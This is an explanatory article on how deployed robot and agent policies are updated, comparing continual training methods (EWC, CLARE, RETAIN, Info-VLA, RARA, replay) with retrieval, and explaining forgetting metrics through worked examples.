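# Continual Training Versus Retrieval for Updating Deployed Robot and Agent Models

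## What it means to update a deployed robot or agent model

Updating a deployed model means changing how a robot or software agent behaves after it has gone into use, so that it can take on new tasks, cope with changed surroundings or stop repeating a mistake. Developers have two main ways to do this, which some systems combine. In continual training, they train the existing model further on new data, which changes the numbers inside its neural network (the weights). In retrieval, they leave the weights unchanged and store new material, such as recorded demonstrations or written notes, outside the network. Software then fetches the relevant items whenever the model has to act.

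*π0.7* (2026), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's announcement of a general-purpose robot model, describes a case where the choice between continual training and retrieval comes up. Staff told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. When they later searched the training data for anything similar, they found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and some material from a public dataset recorded on a different arm. The robot did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when staff then talked it through the task one step at a time.

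At this point nothing lasting has changed. The coaching was extra input during one attempt, and the robot will need it again tomorrow. To keep the new ability, someone has to store it. Physical Intelligence stored it in weights. After several coached attempts, the company used the instructions to train a high-level policy, a model that issues the step-by-step commands in the coach's place. It could instead have saved the instructions in a text file and had the software add them to the robot's input whenever a user mentioned the air fryer, without changing any network. Either method might get the sweet potato cooked, but they differ in how they affect the robot's existing abilities and how easily someone can undo the change.

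### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the learned model that chooses a robot's or agent's next action based on its observations and instructions. On robots, the policy is now often a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Huihan Liu et al., 2026) describes how VLAs are usually built. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on recorded robot movements. In use, the VLA receives camera images, readings from the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove". The image-and-text part turns these into an internal representation, which the action head turns into a short sequence of movements.

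The movement training is mostly behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, perhaps fifty times. Training then adjusts the weights until the policy's output at each recorded moment comes close to what the person did. With k tasks, the quantity to minimise is

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ) / k

where Lₚ is the policy's average imitation error on the demonstrations of task p.

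Full retraining minimises the whole sum on old and new data together, and researchers judge less demanding updates against it. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a widely used robot benchmark, treats joint training on all tasks as the upper bound for any method that learns the tasks in order. This is a working convention, because joint training is not guaranteed to give the best score on every task. Full retraining also takes a great deal of computation and is possible only if someone kept all the old data.

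Continual training goes through the tasks one at a time, and the earlier demonstrations are no longer fully available when it reaches task k. Minimising Lₖ alone is sequential fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues use as their lower bound. Lₖ does not penalise errors on the first k − 1 tasks, so those errors can rise sharply as training overwrites weights that the old skills relied on. A large rise is called catastrophic forgetting.

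A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools or acting in some environment. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, put each of those steps into a formula:

aₜ ∼ π(I, oₜ, mₜ), with mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

At step t, the policy π produces an action aₜ from the fixed instructions I, the current observation oₜ and the material mₜ retrieved for that step from the external store M. An item in M that the search fails to find has no effect on the action. The same description applies to a robot policy that retrieves demonstrations, with images and movements in place of text.

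### Two places to put new experience

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark that takes agents through series of linked professional assignments, give a formulation that covers both routes:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for what the system keeps outside them, and e for new experience, such as demonstrations, logs of tool calls, rewards, or a user's corrections. U is the procedure that turns the old pair (θₙ, sₙ) into the new pair (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁). Continual training changes θ, while retrieval with a frozen model keeps θ fixed and changes s, so the right-hand side reduces to (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). A system that stores each failure the day it happens and trains on the accumulated failures once a month changes both.

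Zhao and colleagues include in s all learning state outside the weights, even old training examples kept for replay. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training on a new one. But a policy never reads its replay buffer while acting. The buffer affects behaviour only through the next round of training, so it belongs with continual training, and the term "external store" is best kept for material that the system looks up in use.

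A second complication is that the component that searches the store can be a trained network. Zhao and colleagues classify such a component under s, provided the main language model stays fixed. "Frozen" therefore describes the main model, and other parts of the system may still be in training. The air fryer example raises a similar question, since the company trained the model that issues commands, which is separate from the one that moves the arms.

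Storing more information does not necessarily make an agent better. An agent can carry its files and records from one job to the next and still repeat the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that only a sequence of attempts, with chances to reuse earlier experience, can show improvement.

### Four kinds of change

Liu and colleagues divide the knowledge a skill requires into declarative knowledge (what things are and where they are) and procedural knowledge (how to do something). Their example is a robot that could once fetch juice from a fridge but no longer can after learning other tasks. It may have forgotten where the juice is or how to open the door, and the failure looks the same in both cases. The two kinds of knowledge also differ in how easily they can be stored. A sentence can record where the juice is, but the feel of a sticking fridge door is much harder to write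 down, so a store for robots may have to hold recorded movements instead of text.

Conditions can also change while the task stays the same, such as when an object has moved or turned, or the lighting has changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot trained to pick up red pencils and then asked to pick up blue ones. Ideally, the policy generalises well enough to handle the blue pencils without an update. An update is necessary only where the policy fails to generalise, and it may be hard to predict where that will happen.

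When a fact or rule changes, the old behaviour becomes wrong. Suppose a hospital moves its linen room from the second floor to the fourth. A delivery robot's stored note about the second floor still matches a search for "linen room" as well as before. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign, because it stays relevant in meaning after it has stopped being true. Adding the new fact is not enough if the search can still return the old one instead, or if the weights can still produce the old habit. This is also the only case in which forgetting is the aim. A robot that still goes to the second floor would get a perfect retention score on last month's test, so the test has to change along with the rule.

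A user's preference may apply only to that user. For example, one household wants its mugs stored upside down and the neighbours do not. Zhao and colleagues list user preferences separately from professional rules among the things agents should carry forward. This separation matters in practice because training the mug preference into weights that thousands of robots share would make them all store mugs upside down. Per-user notes avoid this, and so would a small set of extra weights for each user, though all those sets would need managing.

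### Scoring an update

The standard metrics assume a sequence of new tasks, so they fit the first kind of change best. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) established the usual procedure, which is to test the model on every task after each stage of training and record the scores in a grid. The numbers below are invented and give the percentage of successful attempts.

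| Stage | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 90 | – | – |
| After learning task 2 | 60 | 85 | – |
| After learning task 3 | 45 | 70 | 80 |

The final average score is the mean of the bottom row, (45 + 70 + 80) / 3 = 65. Some papers average each task's score immediately after its own training (the diagonal), which here gives a higher figure of 85. The "average success rate" that Huihan Liu and colleagues report appears to be this second kind, judging by the forgetting figures beside it, so it probably doesn't measure performance at the end of the sequence.

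Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in earlier tasks' scores after later training. It compares the bottom row with the diagonal, leaving out the last task because nothing follows it. Task 1 fell by 45 points and task 2 by 15, so BWT is (−45 − 15) / 2 = −30. A positive value would mean that later training had raised scores on the earlier tasks.

Negative backward transfer (NBT) reverses the sign of BWT, so positive values mean forgetting. The version that Liu and colleagues introduced for robots also averages over every later stage, while BWT uses only the last one. Task 1 was 30 points down after the second stage and 45 down after the third, a mean loss of 37.5. Task 2 has only one later stage, with a loss of 15. NBT is the average of these two losses, 26.25, while BWT is −30. The gap in size would be wider if task 1 had dropped to 60 and then recovered to 90, because it would contribute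 zero to BWT but a mean loss of 15 to NBT.

The published formula divides by the total number of tasks, including the last one, even though no later stage follows in which performance on that task could drop. Counting its loss as zero would turn 26.25 into 17.5. With the ten-task sequences common in robot experiments, including or excluding the last task changes the result by a tenth, which is enough to matter when two methods are close.

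Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on later tasks, and its definitions differ completely. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the score on each task just before training on it, subtract the score of an untrained network, and average the differences. If the policy in the example had scored 10 on task 2 and 20 on task 3 before training on them, and an untrained network scored 0 on both, forward transfer would be 15.

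Liu and colleagues use the same name, forward transfer (FWT), for the success rate averaged over eleven checkpoints from the start to the end of training on the new task. *SPECI* (2025) describes this quantity as the speed of adaptation. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) adds that every checkpoint after the best one is given the best one's score, as if training had stopped there. If four checkpoints score 20, 60, 80 and 80, the average is 60. *LiMoDE* (2026) computes forward transfer from the maximum success rate, which would give 80. FWT values in different tables therefore cannot be compared without checking the definitions.

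A low forgetting score means little on its own. A second policy that reached only 20 on each of the three tasks and stayed there would have a BWT and NBT of zero, indicating no forgetting, but its final average would be 20, compared with the first policy's 65. Huihan Liu and colleagues warn that a low forgetting score can come from a poor ability to learn new tasks (low plasticity) as well as from real retention.

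They also point out that plain NBT penalises good learners more. A fall from 90 to 0 counts as 90 points and a fall from 40 to 0 as 40, though both models have completely forgotten the task. They instead divide each loss by the score it fell from, so that complete forgetting always counts as 1. In the worked example this gives about 0.42 for task 1, 0.18 for task 2 and 0.30 on average. But the normalised figure would still be zero for the policy stuck at 20, so the scores right after learning must be reported with it. Another option is the area under the success-rate curve (AUC), which Liu and colleagues report. It averages each task's learning-phase score with all its later scores, and is high only for a model that both learns and retains.

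This arithmetic is the same whether an update changes the weights or an external store. If the weights stay frozen, the rows of the grid can be successive states of the store. Scores on earlier tasks could still fall if new entries crowd out the ones an old task needs.

### Test environments

Three simulated environments recur in the experiments. LIBERO, from Liu and colleagues, has 130 robot manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing, either where the objects are (LIBERO-Spatial), which object to pick up (LIBERO-Object) or what to do with the objects (LIBERO-Goal). The other hundred tasks mix all three kinds of variation, and the ten longest form a suite called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

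*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns simulated household chores into text games. An agent reads a description of the room and replies with commands, such as going to a shelf or taking a mug. There are six types of chore, and separate test sets use rooms familiar from training and new rooms. *Multi²* (2026), an agent paper that still uses the benchmark, gives the example of cleaning a spatula and putting it on the dining table. The agent succeeds only if it completes the full instruction.

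*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is also all text. It is built around the elementary-school curriculum and has 30 tasks across ten topics. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity by wiring it into a circuit and seeing whether a bulb lights. Scores run from 0 to 1 with credit for intermediate steps, so an average of 0.6 does not mean that the agent finished 60 per cent of its tasks.

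## Why new training erases old skills, and methods that limit changes to the weights

Sequential fine-tuning damages old skills because all tasks share one set of weights. A robot uses the same weights to reach for a drawer handle and for a bowl, so training it only on bowls can make it worse at handling drawers. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, which they called "catastrophic interference", in networks much smaller than today's.

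Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that a large network can perform a task equally well with many settings of its weights. A good setting for the new task therefore probably exists close to the one found for the old task, but nothing steers ordinary training towards it.

### What an update costs an old skill

Write A(θ) for the policy's loss on the old task and B(θ) for its loss on the new one. Training on the old task ended at weights θ*, near a minimum of A. Training on the new task then changes the weights by D, a list with one entry per weight. For a small D, the old task's loss becomes approximately

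A(θ* + D) ≈ A(θ*) + g′D + ½ D′HD

Here g is the slope of A at θ*, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the middle term disappears. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace H with the Fisher information matrix F, which is equivalent to H near a minimum and can be calculated from first derivatives alone. The old task's loss then rises by about ½ D′FD.

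In a network with two weights and F = diag(10, 0.1), the old task is a hundred times more sensitive to the first weight than to the second. The update (0.5, 0.5) raises the old task's loss by ½(10 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25), or about 1.26. The update (0, 0.7) is almost the same length but raises the loss by only ½(0.1 × 0.49), or about 0.025, which is roughly fifty times less. Because the entries of D are squared, doubling any update quadruples the increase in loss.

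The approximation fails for large steps, where the loss is no longer shaped like a simple bowl and the real damage may be much larger or smaller than estimated. It also fails if training on the old task stopped well short of a minimum, because the slope is then not zero and g′D can add to the damage or reduce it. Even an accurate figure for A measures only imitation error. A small increase in that error may make no difference when a robot carries a sponge but ruin every attempt to push in a plug.

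The size and direction of D also depend on how the policy is trained. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes large VLAs as natural continual learners under reinforcement learning.

Forgetting is different from loss of plasticity, which is a decline in the network's ability to learn new tasks after long training. In *CLARE*, Römer, Zhang and colleagues name both as obstacles to continual learning. In a grid of scores like the one used for backward transfer, forgetting makes scores fall down a column. Loss of plasticity makes them fall along the diagonal, so later tasks score lower right after their own training than earlier tasks of similar difficulty. A method that protects old skills can also lower the diagonal scores by restricting changes to the weights too much, but its users can relax the restriction. A network that has lost plasticity learns poorly even with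 no restriction.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Full retraining would minimise A(θ) + B(θ), but without the old data nobody can compute A at the new weights. The expansion offers a substitute that needs only θ* and F. Putting it in place of A, dropping the constant A(θ*) and keeping only the diagonal of F gives the loss that Kirkpatrick and colleagues call elastic weight consolidation (EWC):

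B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Each weight behaves as if a spring of stiffness Fᵢ were pulling it back to its old value. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the same formula from probability. They treat the information in the old data about the weights as prior knowledge for the new task, and approximate it with a bell curve centred on θ*. The curve is narrow for sensitive weights and wide for the rest.

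To illustrate this effect in the two-weight network, suppose the new task's loss is ½[(D₁ − 1)² + (D₂ − 1)²], which starts at 1 and reaches zero when both weights rise by 1. The table below gives the results for λ = 1. Its middle row uses the average of the two sensitivities, 5.05, for both weights.

| Penalty | Change in the two weights | Rise in old task's loss | New task's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
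| None | 1, 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal stiffness | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| EWC | 0.09, 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The equal penalty does worse than EWC on both tasks. It mostly protects a weight that hardly matters to the old task, and so blocks a change that would have helped the new task with little harm to the old one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They trained one on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels of every image shuffled in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles. An equal penalty on all weights reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the next shuffle properly. With EWC, the network remembered the earlier shuffles and learned the new ones. They then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with total scores scaled so that 10 meant human level on every game. Agents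 with plain training never scored above 1 in total. EWC agents learned several games but scored lower in total than ten separately trained networks. The Atari agents also had a short-term replay buffer for each game and a few game-specific weights, so their results weren't due to the penalty alone.

Using only the diagonal of F is a serious simplification. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which means 4 × 10¹⁶ numbers for a policy with 200 million weights. Keeping one number per weight makes EWC practical, but it ignores how weights act together. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, and all four entries of F are 5. If both weights rise by 0.5, the full matrix gives a penalty of ½ × 5 × (0.5 + 0.5)² = 2.5. The diagonal alone gives 1.25, so EWC protects too little. If one weight rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.5, the output doesn't change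 and the full matrix gives no penalty. EWC still applies a penalty of 1.25, which discourages a harmless change that the new task may need.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found evidence that some weights get too little protection. They added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fᵢ did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates did carry information. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect according to F did as much damage as the noise on low-Fᵢ weights, so F underestimated the importance of some weights. The test can't separate the error caused by ignoring pairs of weights from the error caused by measuring sensitivity at a single point.

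The diagonal can also be computed in more than one way, and researchers seldom report which one they used. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, starts from the standard definition. For each old input, the derivative of each possible output's log-probability with respect to weight i is squared, and the squares are averaged over the outputs, weighted by the model's probabilities. The results are then averaged over the inputs. Common shortcuts use only the correct output, or sum the derivatives over a batch of examples before squaring. Summing first lets a derivative of +3 on one example cancel −3 on another, which makes a sensitive weight look unimportant.

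Van de Ven compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, split into five two-class tasks. Final accuracy was 84.9 per cent with the exact calculation, between 83.3 and 83.8 with the shortcuts and 69.5 without EWC. An exact calculation on just 500 old examples reached 84.6 and took about a third less training time than the full calculation. The choice of method therefore changed accuracy by less than two points, much less than omitting EWC did. On an easier digit benchmark, all the methods did about equally well at their best settings, but the batch shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation. A robotics team that copies λ from another paper may therefore get almost no protection, or a policy that can barely learn.

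For a third task, the original EWC paper allows a separate penalty for each earlier task. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks and that Ferenc Huszár questioned its extension to more in 2018. The weights after the second task already reflect the penalty for the first, so penalties around both sets of weights count the first task twice. The alternative is a single running penalty centred on the latest weights, with sensitivities accumulated over all tasks so far. Neither version is guaranteed to work well on a robot, and EWC has scored far below replay in tests on VLAs.

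### CLARE: new modules for new tasks

If old weights never change, new training cannot overwrite them. CLARE, from Römer and colleagues, freezes a pretrained VLA and adds small networks called adapters beside some of its layers. An adapter squeezes the layer's input x down to a short list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and expands the result again. The policy adds this output to that of the original layer:

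output = M(x) + W₂ max(0, W₁x)

M is the frozen layer, and W₁ and W₂ are the adapter's weights. Training on a new task changes only the newly added adapters. The adapters need to stay separate because merging LoRA modules into the main weights after each task caused almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning in the same experiments.

The policy must then choose the right adapter at run time without a task label. At each of these layers, CLARE trains an autoencoder for each task. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses the layer's input and then reconstructs it. One trained on drawer scenes reconstructs drawer scenes well and other scenes badly. Each layer runs all its autoencoders and uses the adapter linked to the one with the smallest reconstruction error.

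The same errors determine whether a new task needs a new adapter. Before training, the software runs the new demonstrations through the existing autoencoders and measures how far the errors exceed their usual range. If the excess is above a threshold for every autoencoder in a layer, that layer gets a new adapter. Otherwise, the layer reuses the existing adapter that fits best and adds only an autoencoder that points to it. If no layer meets the condition for a new adapter, CLARE still adds one at the shallowest layer, because Römer and colleagues found that every task needed some new weights.

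The experiments used sequences of ten LIBERO tasks after pretraining on 90 others. On LIBERO-Long, sequential fine-tuning of the whole model averaged 76.1 per cent right after learning each task, but its area under the success-rate curve was only 22.4. CLARE averaged 75.0 per cent after learning and kept an area of 75.1, compared with 60.5 for replay. CLARE forgot very little, with a negative backward transfer (NBT) of 1.9. On the other two suites, it learned new tasks less well than full fine-tuning, scoring 4 to 7 points lower right after training. On a sequence of forty tasks, CLARE's NBT was −1.0 and replay's was 23.2.

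The position of the adapters mattered more than their number. In the main model, placing adapters where camera and language information enters the policy gave an area of 75.1 on LIBERO-Long, compared with 41.8 for placing them in the part that generates movements. In a variant of the model, raising the threshold cut the number of adapters from 60 to 16 with only a slight loss of performance and still almost no forgetting.

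Römer and colleagues also taught a real arm five tasks, including stacking bowls and placing a moka pot on a stove. After the last task, CLARE's success rate averaged 64 per cent across the five, against 40 per cent for replay. The arm attempted each task only ten times at each stage. CLARE's success rate on the moka pot task went from 20 to 50 to 30 per cent over three stages, although its adapters for that task stayed frozen after the first. Chance or a different choice of adapter must have caused these changes, so small differences between methods in this experiment are weak evidence that one is better.

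CLARE can still forget a task if it selects the wrong adapter. The selection mechanism also adds memory and computing time. In the real-robot setup, an autoencoder at the input projection had about 6 million weights, while the adapter beside it had 0.4 million. Total memory use grew by about 2 per cent per task, and the added computing time stayed under 3 milliseconds over the five tasks. These results come from a compact policy of about 200 million weights, and nobody has shown that adapter selection stays reliable over hundreds of tasks.

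### RETAIN: averaging old and new weights

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, use a much simpler method. They fine-tune a copy of the policy on the new task, then average its weights θᶠ with the old weights θ*:

merged weights = (1 − α) θ* + α θᶠ = θ* + αD

Yadav and colleagues call the method RETAIN. Setting α = 0 gives the old policy, and α = 1 gives the ordinary fine-tuned one. The loss expansion suggests why a value in between can work. Setting α = 0.5 halves D, which cuts the increase in the old task's loss to a quarter, from 1.26 to 0.32 in the earlier example. If the new task's loss is also bowl-shaped around θᶠ, the halfway point achieves three quarters of the possible improvement on that task. This reasoning holds only if the old and fine-tuned weights lie in one region where the approximation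 works. Yadav and colleagues say they do not fully understand why merging succeeds, though they point to similar explanations from vision and language research.

Merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning differs from stopping the training early. During fine-tuning, the weights followed a strongly curved path, so the straight line between start and finish passed through points they never reached. Lowering the learning rate kept more of the general abilities but made the policy worse at altered versions of the new task.

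Their real-robot tests used the DROID setup, a standard seven-joint Franka arm with cameras on the wrist and beside the table. The starting policy had trained on 76,000 varied recordings from this setup, along with other robot data. The team fine-tuned it separately on about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and 100 of putting plates in a rack, with each task's demonstrations collected in a single scene. They chose α from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 using one altered scene, then tested on two others with changes such as new objects, backgrounds or camera positions.

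Other fine-tuning methods scored 70 to 80 per cent in the familiar scene and 30 to 50 per cent in the altered ones. In the altered scenes, RETAIN scored more than 60 per cent on the plate task and close to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task. It also matched the original policy on 44 other tasks. The scores for the new tasks include partial credit (picking up the eraser earns 0.2, for instance), and each test had ten trials.

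The gains in LIBERO were smaller. Yadav and colleagues pretrained a policy on 117 of the benchmark's tasks and fine-tuned it on three more, with about 45 demonstrations each. Merging again helped in altered scenes, but the best α was between 0.7 and 0.9, and policies too close to the old weights scored almost zero on the new task. They attribute this to the starting policy, which had seen only 5,300 recordings and so had much less general ability to contribute to the merged policy. A separate experiment with plates supports this explanation: merging's advantage in altered scenes grew when the starting policy was trained on all 76,000 DROID recordings instead of 20,000, and grew again with further robot data.

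To add several skills, RETAIN starts each round of fine-tuning from the last merged policy, then averages the fine-tuned weights with that policy's weights. With α = 0.5, this adds half of every new update to the weights. The policy can keep moving further from the original as rounds accumulate, because merging does not automatically shrink earlier updates. Yadav and colleagues tried only two skills in a row, plates and then the whiteboard. The merged policy did better on both than one trained on a mixture of new demonstrations and pretraining data without merging. Two tasks are too few to show whether this would hold after twenty.

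A later comparison found that weight averaging can do much worse than plain fine-tuning on new tasks. In *RARA*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a policy pretrained on real DROID recordings to simulated kitchens. In familiar conditions, RETAIN succeeded 31.1 per cent of the time and plain fine-tuning 69.2 per cent. Kang and colleagues suggest that the move from real to simulated images required such a large change in the weights that the average fell between two good solutions and kept the benefits of neither. RETAIN also did worse in another simulator, where the old and new data came from the same robot and cameras, succeeding 47.0 per cent of the time against 67.4 per cent for fine-tuning. The policy in that simulator was pretrained on only about 2,000 demonstrations, so this result is also consistent with the finding that merging needs a capable starting model. These tests measured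 success only on the new tasks, so they do not show whether RETAIN preserved performance on the old ones.

### Info-VLA and RARA: preserving internal representations

The size of a change in a network's weights doesn't reliably predict how much its computations will change. Some methods therefore let the weights move freely and penalise changes in the network's internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes when turning an image and instruction into an action. This avoids estimating how sensitive the network is to each weight, but it requires old examples on which to compare the representations.

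*Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Info-VLA, a method that keeps one demonstration from each earlier task. After each task, it freezes a copy of the current policy as a "teacher". Training on the next task mixes the new demonstrations with the stored ones and adds two terms, each with a weight of 0.1, to the usual imitation loss.

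One term is low when the new policy's representation of a stored example is close to the teacher's representation of it and far from those of other examples, including ones from the new task. This discourages the policy from confusing old situations with new ones. The other term is low when the new policy's combined image-and-language representations remain statistically dependent on the teacher's. It also penalises differences between their overall distributions, but does not require an exact match on every example.

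Info-VLA's added terms clearly helped, but its scores remained far below those of joint training on all tasks. On LIBERO-Long, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on five tasks together and then added five more one at a time. Info-VLA's final average over all ten was 73.6 per cent, compared with 66.6 for replay with the same single demonstration per task, 10.0 for sequential fine-tuning and 92.4 for joint training. On five LIBERO-Goal tasks learned from the start, the final averages were 64.0 for Info-VLA, 53.6 for replay and 98.4 for joint training.

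Most of the final improvement on LIBERO-Long came from the term that compares individual examples. The final average was 73.5 with that term alone and 68.6 with the other term alone. The success rates are a safer guide to forgetting than the paper's forgetting scores. Those scores are slightly negative for both Info-VLA and plain replay, which would mean that old tasks improved on average, but Info-VLA's average on the first five tasks dropped from 80.8 to 72.8 after just one new task.

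The experiments ran only in simulation and trained only the part of the model that produces actions. The image-and-language encoder stayed frozen, which already protects much of what the policy has learned. It is still unknown how well the two terms would preserve an encoder that was also being trained.

RARA, from Kang and colleagues, also compares representations with those of a frozen copy, but it selects old demonstrations that resemble the new task. It first searches the pretraining data for the 100 demonstrations with the most similar instructions. For a robot learning to open a blender lid, these might show robots removing lids from pots. It then searches those demonstrations for moments with similar movements, allowing for differences in speed, so it can match a gripper closing on the blender lid with one closing on a pot lid.

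Training then has two stages. The first adjusts the image-processing layers so that the representation of each new scene is close to the old policy's representation of matching moments and further from its representations of moments with different movements. The second is ordinary behaviour cloning on the new demonstrations. In both stages, an anchor term penalises any change in how the policy represents the retrieved demonstrations, but the policy never trains to copy the actions in them.

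Despite the search, RARA is a form of continual training, as replay is, because the robot looks up nothing while it acts.

Kang and colleagues tested RARA on 13 tasks, nine in simulation and four on a real arm. RARA raised average success over plain fine-tuning by 9.5 percentage points in familiar conditions and 13.6 in shifted ones, which had changes such as new camera positions, backgrounds or objects. The gains were largest on the real arm, at 16.4 and 19.2 points. In the simulated kitchens where RETAIN did badly, RARA raised success from 69.2 to 74.0 per cent in familiar conditions and from 44.3 to 55.5 per cent in shifted ones.

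RARA's results depend heavily on which old demonstrations it uses. In the simulator that shared its robot and cameras with the old data, replacing the retrieved demonstrations with random ones cut success in familiar conditions to 50.3 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent for plain fine-tuning. When the team allowed only demonstrations of pressing a bell, RARA gained 10.3 points on pressing an alarm clock but lost 20.0 on placing a container. A robot maker with no recordings of a similar skill would do better without RARA.

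These gains also measure performance on the new task. Kang and colleagues did not report success on old tasks after the update, or train a policy on a long sequence. They found that RARA kept the representations of old scenes close to the originals, which makes retention plausible. But their results also show that this evidence is indirect, since a policy that also trained on the actions in the retrieved demonstrations preserved the old representations just as well, yet did no better than plain fine-tuning on the new tasks in familiar conditions.

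### What the methods keep, and what they cannot unlearn

The methods differ in what a maker must store between updates. A frozen copy of the old weights is usually a small burden on a training server. Old recordings, however, may raise privacy problems, and extra modules use memory on the robot itself.

| Method | What it needs from earlier training | Growth with the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
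| EWC | Old weights and one sensitivity value per weight | None with a running penalty; another full set of both per task with separate penalties |
| CLARE | The frozen base policy, all adapters and all autoencoders | The policy grows, by about 2 per cent of memory per task |
| RETAIN | Old weights until the merge; pretraining data too in its stronger version | None |
| Info-VLA | Old weights during training and one demonstration per task | The policy stays the same size; the stored data grow |
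| RARA | Old weights during training and a searchable set of old demonstrations | The policy stays the same size; the data grow if later tasks join the searchable set |

EWC needs no old data during the new training, but someone has to compute the sensitivities while those data are still available. A team that downloads a published policy without its training data cannot compute them properly, but it can still use CLARE or the basic version of RETAIN, which need only the weights.

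All five methods preserve old behaviour, which is a problem when a rule has changed. In the example of the relocated linen room, EWC penalises changes to the weights that send the robot to the old floor. RETAIN mixes part of the old habit back in. CLARE could learn the new route in a fresh adapter, but the corridor and the instruction look the same as before, so the autoencoder for the old route may still be the best match. Info-VLA would keep replaying the old trip until someone deleted it. In RARA, a search for similar instructions would probably return the old trip first, and the anchor would then preserve the policy's representation of it. Before using any of these methods for a correction, the maker has to identify the outdated behaviour and exempt it from protection.

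## Replaying old data during each update

With replay, developers keep some old demonstrations in the training mix. Unlike elastic weight consolidation (EWC), this doesn't require them to estimate which weights an old skill depends on. If an update starts to make the policy worse at imitating an old demonstration, the loss on that demonstration goes up, and later training steps bring it back down. How well replay works depends mostly on how much old data the developers keep and what it shows.

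### One update, step by step

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete replay procedure used to teach real robot arms several tasks in a row. The buffer holds whole recordings, and its total size stays at a fixed fraction of the number collected for one task. With 500 recordings per task and a fraction of 20 per cent, the buffer holds 100 recordings, however many tasks the robot has learned.

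The first task needs no replay. For each later task, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start from the weights that the previous task's training produced.
2. Before each training step, draw a random number to choose the batch, the set of 128 examples behind one adjustment of the weights. With a probability of 20 per cent, the whole batch comes from the buffer. Otherwise it comes from the new task.
3. After training, discard recordings of earlier tasks at random until each task is down to its new, smaller share. Fill the space with randomly chosen recordings of the task just learned.

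The first task therefore has 100 recordings in the buffer after its own training, then 50, 33, 25 and finally 20 after five tasks.

Replayed batches are added to the new task's batches, so replay does not reduce training on the new task. Each task gets about 4,000 steps on its own data. If those steps make up 80 per cent of an update, the update takes 4,000 / 0.8 = 5,000 steps. The first task has no replay, so five tasks take 4,000 + 4 × 5,000 = 24,000 steps.

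The 1,000 replayed batches in each update are split among more tasks as the series goes on. When the robot learns its second task, all 1,000 come from the first. When it learns its fifth, about 250 come from each of the four earlier tasks. Over the whole series, the robot trains on roughly 6,100 batches from the first task and 4,000 from the last.

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Huihan Liu and colleagues store a fixed number of transitions per task, so their replay buffer grows with every task. A transition is a single recorded moment together with the demonstrator's action. Half of their training examples come from the buffer and half from the new task.

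### How much old data a pretrained model needs

Huihan Liu and colleagues trained two VLAs with about 3 billion weights each, Physical Intelligence's Pi0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, on sequences of ten LIBERO tasks. The table gives their negative backward transfer (NBT) in percentage points. The replay column shows results with 1,000 stored transitions per task, about 20 per cent of each task's data.

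| Model and task suite | Sequential fine-tuning | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0, LIBERO-Object | 69.6 | 60.8 | −0.7 |
| Pi0, LIBERO-Long | 56.2 | 54.3 | −7.0 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Object | 75.2 | 76.6 | 0.4 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Long | 75.8 | 72.8 | 8.2 |

EWC hardly reduced forgetting, while replay removed nearly all of it. On LIBERO-Long, replay even let Pi0 improve at earlier tasks as it learned later ones. But it also lowered Pi0's average success right after learning each task, from 64.4 per cent with sequential fine-tuning to 58.6 per cent.

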